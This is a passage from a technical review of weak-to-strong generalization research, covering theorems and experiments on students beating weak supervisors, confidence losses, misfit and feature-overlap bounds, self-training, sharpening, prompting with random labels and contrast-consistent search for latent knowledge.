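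Earlier theorems, including Wei and colleagues', count an input as inconsistent if even one neighbour gets a different answer. Lang and colleagues extend their bounds to students that give most inputs the same answer as most of those inputs' neighbours, which is much closer to how real networks behave.

They tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and skips it if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The table gives the worst result of five training runs.

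| Reviews | Supervisor's error where it gave a label | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. With $\rho$ set to zero, the bound gives 5% and 37%, so it correctly predicts a gain for negative reviews and allows for no gain for positive ones. This is encouraging, but it is one dataset, and the measured expansion is only an estimate. An exact search for the worst-expanding sets is intractable, so Lang and colleagues searched only among sets that a number of trained students produced, and other sets might expand less.

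### The confidence loss

A student can also learn from its own predictions while it is still training on weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this with the loss term that favours confident answers. Let $q$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $p$ the student's. The student's hardened answer $\hat p$ is 1 if $p$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Writing $\text{CE}(p, q)$ for the cross-entropy of the student's answer against a target $q$, the loss is

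$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p,\,q) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p,\,\hat p)$$

This equals ordinary cross-entropy with the target $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha\hat p$, so the student trains on a mixture of the supervisor's answer and its own. Suppose again that the answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 rounds the student's prediction to 0, so with $\alpha=0.75$ the target is $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0=0.175$. The plain loss would pull the student towards 0.7, but this one keeps its answer at "no".

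Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Once $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the target is always on the same side as the student's own answer, whatever the supervisor's label. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early, and later training mostly reinforces the answers the student already gives.

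In this respect the confidence loss resembles early stopping, and the results are consistent with that. When the gap between the models was wide, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak ones raised the PGR by about 0.15 with the plain loss, but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on. Most of the improvement came from the student repeating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

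The loss also assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common among the right answers. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. If only 10% of the right answers were "yes", at least 40% of the hardened answers would be wrong, and the student would learn from them. Balancing usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings. Related confidence losses did badly on very unbalanced data or without balancing. The method is also hard to apply to tasks with many possible answers.

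The method didn't always help. It made small students slightly worse, and it helped little or did harm when the student and supervisor were close in size. It also did poorly on datasets where larger models were less accurate than smaller ones even when trained on true labels. This is what one would expect if reinforcing the student's answers helps only when they are already good. When most of them are wrong, as in the cluster with 60 errors, reinforcing them makes the student worse.

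### Open models and further rounds

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated these experiments with a half-billion-parameter supervisor (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and an eight-billion-parameter student (Llama 3 8B). The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than the plain loss on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was small and not statistically significant ($p=0.135$ on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI points out that the confidence loss also made little difference in the GPT-4 family at roughly these sizes, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains found with wider gaps in size between supervisor and student.

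EleutherAI also tried simple self-training. It had the trained student relabel its training data, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the new labels, and then repeated the process once. A new student that copied the first perfectly would have done no worse, and an imperfect copy might have reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors, but performance didn't consistently improve.

Burns and colleagues had some success with a chain of different models, each of which labels data for a slightly larger one. On chess, two intermediate models raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. The gains were small on the language tasks and absent on reward modelling. This pattern makes sense because a wide gap between student and supervisor lowered the PGR only on chess.

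Another EleutherAI experiment tested voting among neighbours almost directly. For each input, a probe found the 50 training inputs with the most similar activations in the pretrained student and averaged their weak labels. It did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on many datasets, and on most of them using more neighbours made it even worse. Using the probe to remove or replace suspicious labels didn't help either. Two inputs can have similar activations because they share a topic or a style, so distance in the raw activations is probably a poor predictor of whether they share an answer.

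### What repetition does without pretraining

Self-distillation is self-training in which a model retrains on its own predictions for its original training inputs, with the same architecture each time. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyse it for kernel models, which have no pretraining. Their models use a penalty like the ridge penalty. If its strength $\lambda$ stays the same, $r$ rounds leave

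$$\left(\frac{\psi}{\psi+\lambda}\right)^r$$

of a component with eigenvalue $\psi$, so repetition removes slow components much faster than fast ones.

The earlier kernel example shows the effect. In it, the supervisor has an error of 0.05, the truth has an eigenvalue of 1, and the stray components have an eigenvalue of 0.01. Suppose the student trains on the supervisor's outputs in the first round and on its own outputs in every later round, with $\lambda=0.01$.

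| Rounds | Part of the supervisor's true component left | Part of its stray components left | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 0.015 |
| 2 | 98% | 25% | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 97% | 13% | 0.0068 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 30 | 74% | almost none | 0.087 |
| 100 | 37% | almost none | 0.42 |

Mobahi and colleagues find the same pattern in a more complicated case, where the penalty changes each round so that the model always fits its latest labels to within a fixed tolerance. Each round reduces the number of components the model can use, so a few rounds reduce overfitting, but further rounds cause underfitting, until the model outputs zero for every input. Longer training on weak labels has the opposite effect.

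Shrinking a function doesn't change its yes-or-no answers, but repeated self-training can still make them worse if part of the truth is slow to learn and gets removed along with the errors. EleutherAI similarly argues that, after many rounds, a student language model would probably converge on whatever function it learns most easily, even if that function had nothing to do with the task.

### Sharpening

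Language models can sometimes improve without a supervisor. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as "sharpening", or shifting a model's probability towards the responses it already rates highest. In their simplest version, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response.

A model may need training to produce its own most probable response, because that response can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins a solution by factoring with probability 0.6 and by substituting with probability 0.4. After factoring, it is equally likely to finish in either of two ways, so each of those solutions has a probability of 0.3. After substituting, it always finishes the same way, so that solution has a probability of 0.4. Taking the most likely step each time leads to factoring and misses the most probable solution. Long responses have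 far too many possible paths to check, although computing the probability of any given response is easy.

Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better answers than choosing the most likely next token at each step. They then fine-tuned some of the models on the selected responses, and these models also improved. The process lets a model use the information it already has with less computation, but adds no new information.

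The method has two requirements. First, the most probable responses must tend to be correct. This was true of one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on mathematics problems, where correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Second, the model must already give good responses a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues call this coverage, using the word in another sense. If a good response has a probability of one in 1,000, 50 samples have only a 5% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples. They prove that a limit of this kind applies to any method that only samples from the original model, though reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can get around it.

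Sharpening supports the knowledge account of weak-to-strong generalization only if the model had the knowledge before it saw the weak labels. Everything the model gains from sharpening was already in it, but that knowledge could have come from the weak labels. Low-temperature sampling, a step-by-step form of sharpening, helped the chess models and the students of invented facts, which had learned the right answers from their flawed training data.

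### What makes two inputs neighbours

The expansion theorems are compatible with both accounts because they hold for any definition of a neighbour. If people choose the transformations by hand, the student needs no pretraining, and its tendency to treat transformed inputs alike is an inductive bias. *Self-Training*, a 2022 survey, reports another result of this kind, a proof that a linear model with a decent start from a few labels can reach the true rule by self-training on enough unlabelled data.

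Hand-chosen transformations still contain some human knowledge of the task. A student that had to treat mirror images alike would do well on animals, because a mirrored cat is still a cat, but badly on letters, because a mirrored b looks like a d.

Changes that preserve the answer are much harder to list for text, and pretraining usually defines the neighbours. Lang and colleagues' examples of neighbours are fluent paraphrases and inputs that are close together in a model's representation. They used a pretrained paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to find neighbours for their film reviews. They also describe a student that only counts words. It could fit the weak labels perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", but it would then copy every error and have to guess on the reviews the supervisor skipped. A penalty on large weights might spread some weight to other words, so a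 generic bias could help a little. But the SentenceBERT student's features already grouped reviews by meaning, which made the supervisor's rule harder to copy.

Pretraining can also turn hand-chosen neighbours into learned ones. Some image models are pretrained to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. Wei and colleagues suggest that, if the data satisfy the expansion assumption, this similarity spreads from each picture to its whole class. A student that starts from such a model has a representation learned from data but shaped by transformations that people chose.

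It is less clear how much neighbours contribute in large language models. Burns and colleagues had students rephrase their inputs and penalized them for answering the two versions differently, much as the theory recommends. This brought no improvement on the datasets they tried, though they didn't tune the method carefully. The pretrained students may already have treated paraphrases alike, so that the penalty had no effect, or agreement between paraphrases may not have been what corrected the errors. One could find out by checking whether students mainly correct errors on inputs whose paraphrases the supervisor labelled correctly.

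A pretrained representation can also group inputs in the wrong way. A model that has learned to predict human judgments very well may group arguments that mislead people in the same way. Most of the human labels in such a group would be wrong, and self-training would change the few correct answers to match them.

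## Pretrained representations: knowledge that works as a bias

A student may also fail to copy an error because its features can't express it. This is how the Mandarin speaker who had never come across the name Xu could improve on "zoo". Pretraining can narrow a network's choices in the same way if it supplies features that make the right rule easy to express and the supervisor's mistakes hard.

### The misfit theorem

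Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into an inequality. Their student has a fixed representation followed by a small trainable part, usually a final layer that forms a weighted sum of the features. The supervisor can be any function at all. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. Measuring errors as average squared differences from the truth, they prove that

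$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. So the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

The proof is geometric. It represents each function as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions. The functions the student can compute by changing its final layer form a region. Training on unlimited weak labels picks the point in this region closest to the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the region contains the true function and is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

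The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would reach a point closer to the supervisor. That point would still be inside the region, because the region is convex, so the student would not be the closest point. In a triangle with an angle of 90° or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. That side runs from the supervisor to the truth, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

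The same argument works in symbols. Write $w$ for the supervisor's function, $s$ for the student's and $f^*$ for the truth, and let $\langle a,b\rangle$ be the average product of two functions. If the student moves a fraction $h$ of the way towards the truth, its squared distance from the supervisor becomes

$$\|w-s\|^2 - 2h\,\langle w-s,\,f^*-s\rangle + h^2\,\|f^*-s\|^2$$

For small $h$ the last term is negligible, so the distance would fall if the average product were positive. The student is already as close as it can get, so the product must be zero or negative, which means the angle is at least 90°. If the trainable part is a linear layer with no penalty on its weights, the region is flat and has no edges. The angle is then exactly 90°, and the student's gain equals the misfit.

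### Where the features come from

The proof doesn't depend on how the student got its features, which could come from pretraining, random weights or an engineer. A speech synthesizer built to produce only Mandarin syllables can't say "zoo" either, though it has learned nothing from data. The theorem therefore supports neither account of weak-to-strong generalization by itself. It doesn't explain why a student has features that can express the truth but not its supervisor's errors.

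If the features can express the supervisor's errors as well as the truth, a fully trained student copies its supervisor. The misfit is then zero, and the theorem guarantees no gain. This happens to the infinitely wide students of kernel theory, which is why they need early stopping. If the features can't express the truth, the misfit can be large without any gain. For example, a student that can only output zero disagrees greatly with its supervisor but is usually worse.

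Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to a student whose best possible error is a small number $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. The guarantee then weakens by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 could weaken it by about 0.1, which is more than the whole gain of 0.08 in the example.

Simulations by Charikar and colleagues show how much the quality of the features matters. A two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student learned their features from ten related tasks with 2,000 examples each. The researchers then froze the features and ran the weak-to-strong experiment on 100 new tasks. The student's gain over the supervisor almost exactly equaled its misfit. When they reduced the pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, the student was instead less accurate than the supervisor, by about the amount of the misfit. The smaller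 network had learned better features from the limited data. In this simulation, the larger architecture helped only after enough pretraining, and the simpler architecture's generic bias was more useful when data were scarce.

Another test of the theorem used real chemical data, where the tasks were to predict properties such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were two-layer transformers with much less pretraining. Again the gain closely followed the misfit. This suggests that, among students trained by different supervisors, one should pick the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. On one dataset with eight supervisors, this rule picked the best student. However, the students' actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than these differences, so the theorem's assumptions held only roughly.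 The rule also requires some true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

The theorem covers squared error, not the classification that most weak-to-strong experiments measure. Full fine-tuning changes the features as well as the final layer, so the functions the student can learn no longer form a convex set.

### Directions that only one model represents

The misfit theorem quantifies how much a student gains but doesn't identify which of its supervisor's errors it copies. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) determine this by comparing the student's features with the supervisor's, and they include an example small enough to work out in full.

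Let the label $y$ be a normally distributed number with variance 1. The student has one strong feature, which is exactly $y$, and a huge number of faint features that are pure noise. The supervisor's strong feature mixes $y$ with an unrelated quantity $\zeta$, also of variance 1, and is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$. The best prediction of $y$ from this feature is

$$0.6\,y + 0.49\,\zeta$$

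The supervisor's error is $0.4^2 + 0.24 = 0.40$, where 0.16 comes from the missing part of $y$ and 0.24 from $\zeta$. The student has no feature that predicts $\zeta$ on new inputs, so it learns $0.6\,y$ and has an error of 0.16. This equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit of 0.24, which matches the theorem.

The student's representation contains $y$ exactly, but the student learns to predict only $0.6y$ because the weak labels contain only that fraction of $y$. Its error is the square of its supervisor's, which is close to the quadratic lower bound for students that start from zero. If the task were only to predict whether $y$ is positive, the supervisor would be right 78% of the time and the student almost always, because $0.6y$ has the same sign as $y$.

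The student in this example fits the weak labels almost perfectly on the training inputs. Its faint features let it memorise each stray $\zeta$, as in Wu and Sahai's benign overfitting, but they barely affect its predictions on new inputs. Predicting a gain from the misfit therefore requires measuring the misfit on inputs that the student didn't train on.

For the general case, Xue and colleagues write $P_w$ for the operation that keeps the part of a set of labels that the supervisor's main features can express, and $P_s$ for the same operation with the student's features. With $n$ inputs and true labels $y$, the average squared difference between the student and its ceiling is approximately

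$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|P_s\,(I-P_w)\,y\big\|^2$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the true labels, removes everything the supervisor can express, and keeps the part of the remainder that the student can express. In the example, removing the supervisor's prediction from $y$ leaves $0.4\,y - 0.49\,\zeta$. The student can express only the first term, so the result is 0.16. A student therefore falls short of its ceiling exactly where it could represent something its supervisor couldn't.

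Xue and colleagues turn this into a score that needs no labels, by measuring how much the space the student can express overlaps with the space the supervisor can't. They tested it in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors:

- MolBERT learned to predict molecular properties from 150 small transformers.
- A leading text-embedding model learned to classify moral judgments from 22 other embedding models.
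- Qwen-7B, a language model, learned three language tasks from 28 smaller language models. Here they fine-tuned the whole student.

In all three settings, a smaller overlap went with a more accurate student. The score also predicted student accuracy among small language models, where supervisor size predicted very little. These results are good evidence that the relation between two models' features matters in practice. But each test used a single pretrained student, so the tests show which supervisors are better but not whether a student needs pretraining. Part of the correlation probably arises because a better supervisor leaves less unexpressed.

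Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study the opposite case, where the supervisor has features that the student lacks. They assume that either model's features are nearly sufficient for the task, so most of the supervisor's error comes from noise in its own training labels. Their example is recognising the make of a car. The supervisor uses the design of the whole car, which takes many features to describe, and the student uses the logo, which takes few. The supervisor's mistakes depend on design details unrelated to the logo, so they act like random errors in the student's training and average out.

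Let the supervisor use $d_w$ directions and the student $d_s$, with an overlap of $k$, and let the student train on $N$ weak labels. The part of the student's error that comes from noise, as a fraction of the supervisor's, is

$$\frac{k + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - k)}{d_w}$$

With $d_w = 200$, $d_s = 100$ and 10,000 weak labels, 6% of the supervisor's noise remains in the student if the two models share 10 directions, and 46% remains if they share 90. If noise is the only source of error, the corresponding PGRs are at least 0.94 and 0.54. More weak labels reduce the noise only in the supervisor's directions that the student lacks, because in shared directions the student learns the noise as if it were part of the task.

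Taken together, the two papers distinguish three kinds of direction:

| Which models represent the direction | What the student learns there |
|---|---|
| Both | The supervisor's answer, including its noise |
| Only the supervisor | Almost nothing, so the supervisor's noise averages out |
| Only the student | Almost nothing, because the weak labels contain nothing about it |

Dong and colleagues tested their theory by having models estimate people's ages from about 24,000 photographs of faces. The student was CLIP, a pretrained image model, and the supervisors were five sizes of ResNet, an older family of convolutional networks. The student tended to recover more of the gap when less of the supervisor's feature space overlapped with its own. It also recovered more when the researchers added random noise to the labels, which is expected if the gain comes from removing noise. In simulations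 with very little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

Dong and colleagues' simulations also compare the student with a copy of itself trained directly on the supervisor's small set of true labels, a comparison that PGR leaves out. When the overlap was large, the student beat its supervisor but did worse than this copy.

Pretraining affects this theory's predictions through $d_s$. Dong and colleagues cite Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that better pretrained models can learn a task by adjusting fewer directions. A smaller $d_s$ makes averaging faster and leaves less room for overlap. But as with the misfit theorem, the formula is the same for features that don't come from pretraining.

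### Gains and the similarity of mistakes

Comparing internal features is difficult for large models, and many developers don't release them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the models' answers instead. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure corrects for that. It has the form

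$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if their mistakes were independent. For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

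Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, using the confidence loss. The supervisors had one to three billion parameters and the students seven to nine billion. The less similar a supervisor's mistakes were to those of the untrained student, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this was due to differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. When Goel and colleagues controlled for those differences, the correlation fell to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. The relation was still statistically significant. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

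The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |

These figures give a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that on questions the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. They attribute this to elicitation, since the supervisor couldn't have taught the student those answers. The student was already fairly accurate before it saw any weak labels, so it would probably have given many of these answers anyway.

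On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisor must have passed on knowledge that the student lacked. If so, the usual experiment sets the ceiling too low by using the accuracy of the student trained on true labels. Either that student or the supervisor was right on 89.2% of questions, so a student that combined what both knew could have a PGR above 1.

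The 42.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing on these yes-or-no tasks is right half the time. Two training runs of the same model also differ on borderline questions, even with the same labels. To find out how much the supervisor contributed, one would have to train a second student on true labels and count how often it correctly answers questions the first got wrong.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found further evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If dissimilar mistakes cause larger gains, weak-to-strong training may become less effective as models improve, unless developers find ways to keep supervisors and students different.

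### Features that change during training

The theorems about misfit and overlap hold the student's features fixed, but fine-tuning changes them. Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit linear probes to the model's final layer. The probes reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning on true labels. The probe on the fine-tuned student was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student's activations contained more information about the true labels than its outputs did. Burns and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the right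 concept well.

The knowledge account easily explains this result. The student could already compute the answer, perhaps in an earlier layer, and training on the weak labels brought it to the last layer, where the probe could use it. But a network that learned a new and useful feature from the weak labels would show the same improvement. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would help distinguish these two explanations.

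Features can also improve without any labels for the task. Before training students on reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained them to predict the text of the chatbot replies, ignoring which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best point, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4, compared with the usual 0.1 or so on this task. The weak labels contained the same information as before, so the improvement must have come from the student. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, and the student may have learned from their quality. Pretraining can also supply useful features without the task's labels, as in Burns and colleagues' experiment with the image model DINO.

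### Knowing roughly where to look

Awano and Suzuki model prior knowledge as a smaller space to search. The feature that matters for a task is one direction among $d$ dimensions. Pretraining has told the student that this direction lies in a particular subspace with only $s$ dimensions, but not where in the subspace it lies. The student then trains on a supervisor's scores, and Awano and Suzuki prove that it finds the direction after a number of samples on the order of

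$$s^{3/2}$$

ignoring logarithms. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, this is on the order of 1,000 samples. Without knowledge of the subspace, every possible method needs at least on the order of $d$, or 10,000. The knowledge saves samples as long as $s$ is below $d^{2/3}$, which is about 464 in this case.

The student generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them lie in the known subspace. If all of them did, about $s$ samples, or 100, could be enough in principle. But each of the few inputs outside the subspace can push the weights far in the wrong direction, so the student has to take smaller steps and needs ten times as many samples.

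This is a precise version of the claim that it takes fewer labels to select a feature than to teach one. It explains much less about how a student could beat its supervisor. In the theorem, the student's error in finding the direction can't fall below the supervisor's error. The supervisor must also start out fairly accurate, with an error of at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.1 in the example. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the supervisor's one task while keeping features that the supervisor never had, which it can use for other tasks. That is useful, but the student doesn't become more accurate than its supervisor on the task it was taught, so it isn't weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense.

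A simulation tested the theory with 1,024 dimensions, a 128-dimensional subspace and two related tasks. After 10,000 steps of training on the supervisor's scores, the student's first-task units that had started close enough to the right direction reached an alignment with it of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The second-task units had hardly moved. With ordinary fine-tuning on the true function, the first-task units had still not converged after 20 million steps, and second-task units had drifted towards the first task's feature and lost their own.

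This doesn't mean that weak labels are better than true ones, because the two procedures differed in more than their labels. The inputs for weak-to-strong training lay mostly in the subspace, while those for ordinary fine-tuning were spread over all dimensions. Weak-to-strong training also passed the supervisor's scores through a formula that makes the direction easier to detect. True labels with the same inputs and formula should do at least as well, since the theorem's guarantee only improves as the supervisor's error shrinks.

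Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, also assume that the pretrained student has latent knowledge of the relevant concept. They treat the problem as transferring that concept from the supervisor to the student. They prove that elicitation can work, but that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits. They instead have the student first refine the weak answers through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They prove that refinement overcomes the limits of fine-tuning and show that it works on several alignment tasks with real language models.

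Both proofs assume that the student has latent knowledge, and in both, a student that simply fits weak labels inherits some of its supervisor's limits. Even if the student's latent knowledge includes the answer, or roughly where to find it, training may not lead the student to use it. Xue and colleagues' student had the same problem despite having a perfect feature for $y$.

### Learning a feature without pretraining

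*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves a gain for a student that starts with random weights and has to learn its features from the weak labels. The inputs resemble pictures cut into three patches, two with signals about the label and one with only noise. A signal can be easy or hard to use. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the face might be easy and the tail hard. Some pictures contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some both.

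The supervisor is a linear network, which can't use the hard signals. Each hard signal comes in two opposite forms, as if a tail could point left or right, and the two cancel out in a weighted sum, so the supervisor is right only half the time on pictures with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network with ReLU units, and different units can respond to the two forms.

When a picture shows both a face and a tail, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the face, and the student learns to associate the tail with that label. The student can then recognise a dog from the tail alone. If 10% of pictures contain only hard signals, such as tails, the supervisor's error is at least 5%, while the student's can approach zero.

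This requires pictures with both signals to be much more common than pictures with only hard signals, where the weak labels are no better than chance. With a limited dataset, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. It still classifies new pictures almost perfectly, but only if the dataset is above a certain size.

So even without prior knowledge, a student can learn better features than its supervisor has. It does need an architecture that suits the data. The match is very close here, because the network checks every patch for the same patterns and can handle both forms of a hard signal. Awano and Suzuki object that these convolutional networks are unlike language models, but their own two-layer networks are also unlike them. The proof is best read as a counterexample to the claim that gains from feature learning must come from pretraining. It doesn't show that large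 language models learn their features this way.

Pretrained and untrained students get their information about the hard signals from different sources. A pretrained student may already have a single feature that responds to both the faces and the tails of dogs, while an untrained student has to learn the connection from pictures that show both. One could test this by removing those pictures from the training set and leaving the remaining labels unchanged. The untrained student should lose its gain, because no remaining weak label connects tails with dogs. The pretrained student should keep much of its gain, since learning the label for faces would also teach it the label for tails.

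## Latent knowledge: few labels, no labels and wrong labels

The most direct way to find out what a pretrained student already knows is to remove its labels. If it does about as well with five labels, no labels or random labels, the labels can't be the source of its ability. But some of that ability may not come from pretraining either, because a prompt also contains instructions and example questions, which provide information about the task even when the labels don't.

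### Five examples in a prompt

Burns and colleagues compared three ways of getting answers from their models on seven of the language tasks: asking each question directly (zero-shot prompting), putting five solved examples before it (five-shot prompting), and fine-tuning the model. The examples and the fine-tuning both used true labels. Both kinds of prompting did badly at most model sizes, but in the largest models, five-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

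Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, enough to choose one of 32 alternatives. By the earlier estimate, learning a linear rule over 10,000 features to 80% accuracy takes about 7,700 bits. The largest models must therefore have selected an ability they already had.

The models were less accurate when the five examples in the prompt had the supervisor's labels instead of true ones, so they did make some use of the labels. For the largest students, prompting with five weak labels still matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was usually better. If 30% of the supervisor's labels are wrong, five of them carry at most 0.6 bits of information, which isn't enough to decide between two equally likely rules. Nearly all of the accuracy must therefore have come from pretraining and the rest of the prompt.

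This is strong evidence of prior knowledge on these tasks, but the tasks may be unusually favourable. Burns and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many of these tasks in some form, such as similar science questions on a forum. They expect that exposure to help prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work best where the model already gives the right text a high probability.

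### Examples with random labels

Solved examples in a prompt might help a model because their labels are correct, or only because they show what the task is. Min and colleagues (2022) tested this by putting wrong labels in the examples, and found that this often did little harm. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) similarly found that most of their models were robust to prompts that began with incorrectly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but correct answers had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar form of the prompt may have caused the drop.

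Work on larger models qualified this result. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, and large models began to give reversed answers, while small models mostly kept their original answers. Pan and colleagues found in the same year that larger models are only a little better at recognising a task from examples, but much better at learning from the labels. A model loses nothing by ignoring random labels, because they contain no information. But a model that follows consistently reversed labels, which do contain information, can evidently learn from labels as well as recognise tasks.

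In 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, measured how far random labels go in Llama 3.1 models that had received no training after pretraining. They used four tasks:

- GSM8K, judging whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct
- TruthfulQA, judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions
- Alpaca, choosing the better of two chatbot replies
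- deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote

On the first three, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking directly and giving the model many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of the result with true labels. On GSM8K, however, accuracy never rose above about 61% with random labels, while it reached about 68% with 16 correctly labelled examples. On the blog posts, the model did noticeably worse with random labels than when asked directly.

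Some of the recovered gap has little to do with the task. In an earlier study of the same datasets, the prompts ended with a stray space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved accuracy a little for direct questions and more for prompts with random labels. A badly formatted prompt can therefore make a model's score before training understate its latent knowledge, and any later training that corrects for the format will look like a gain.

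### A search for truth in the activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find a model's knowledge without using labels or relying on the model's outputs. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.

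Next, a linear probe turns the activations into probabilities, $p^+$ that the "Yes" version is true and $p^-$ that the "No" version is. Training adjusts the probe to lower

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises it when both probabilities are high. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero. The loss doesn't determine whether 1 or 0 means "true", so the researchers scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

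On ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, even after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others too, including datasets with different answer words. CCS also seemed less dependent on the models' outputs. With the misleading prompts that lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by 9.5 points, CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

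These results show that the activations contained information about the answers before anyone supplied a label. They are weaker evidence that negation is what identifies the truth, because a standard statistical method averaged 70.1% without using the consistency loss. That method finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

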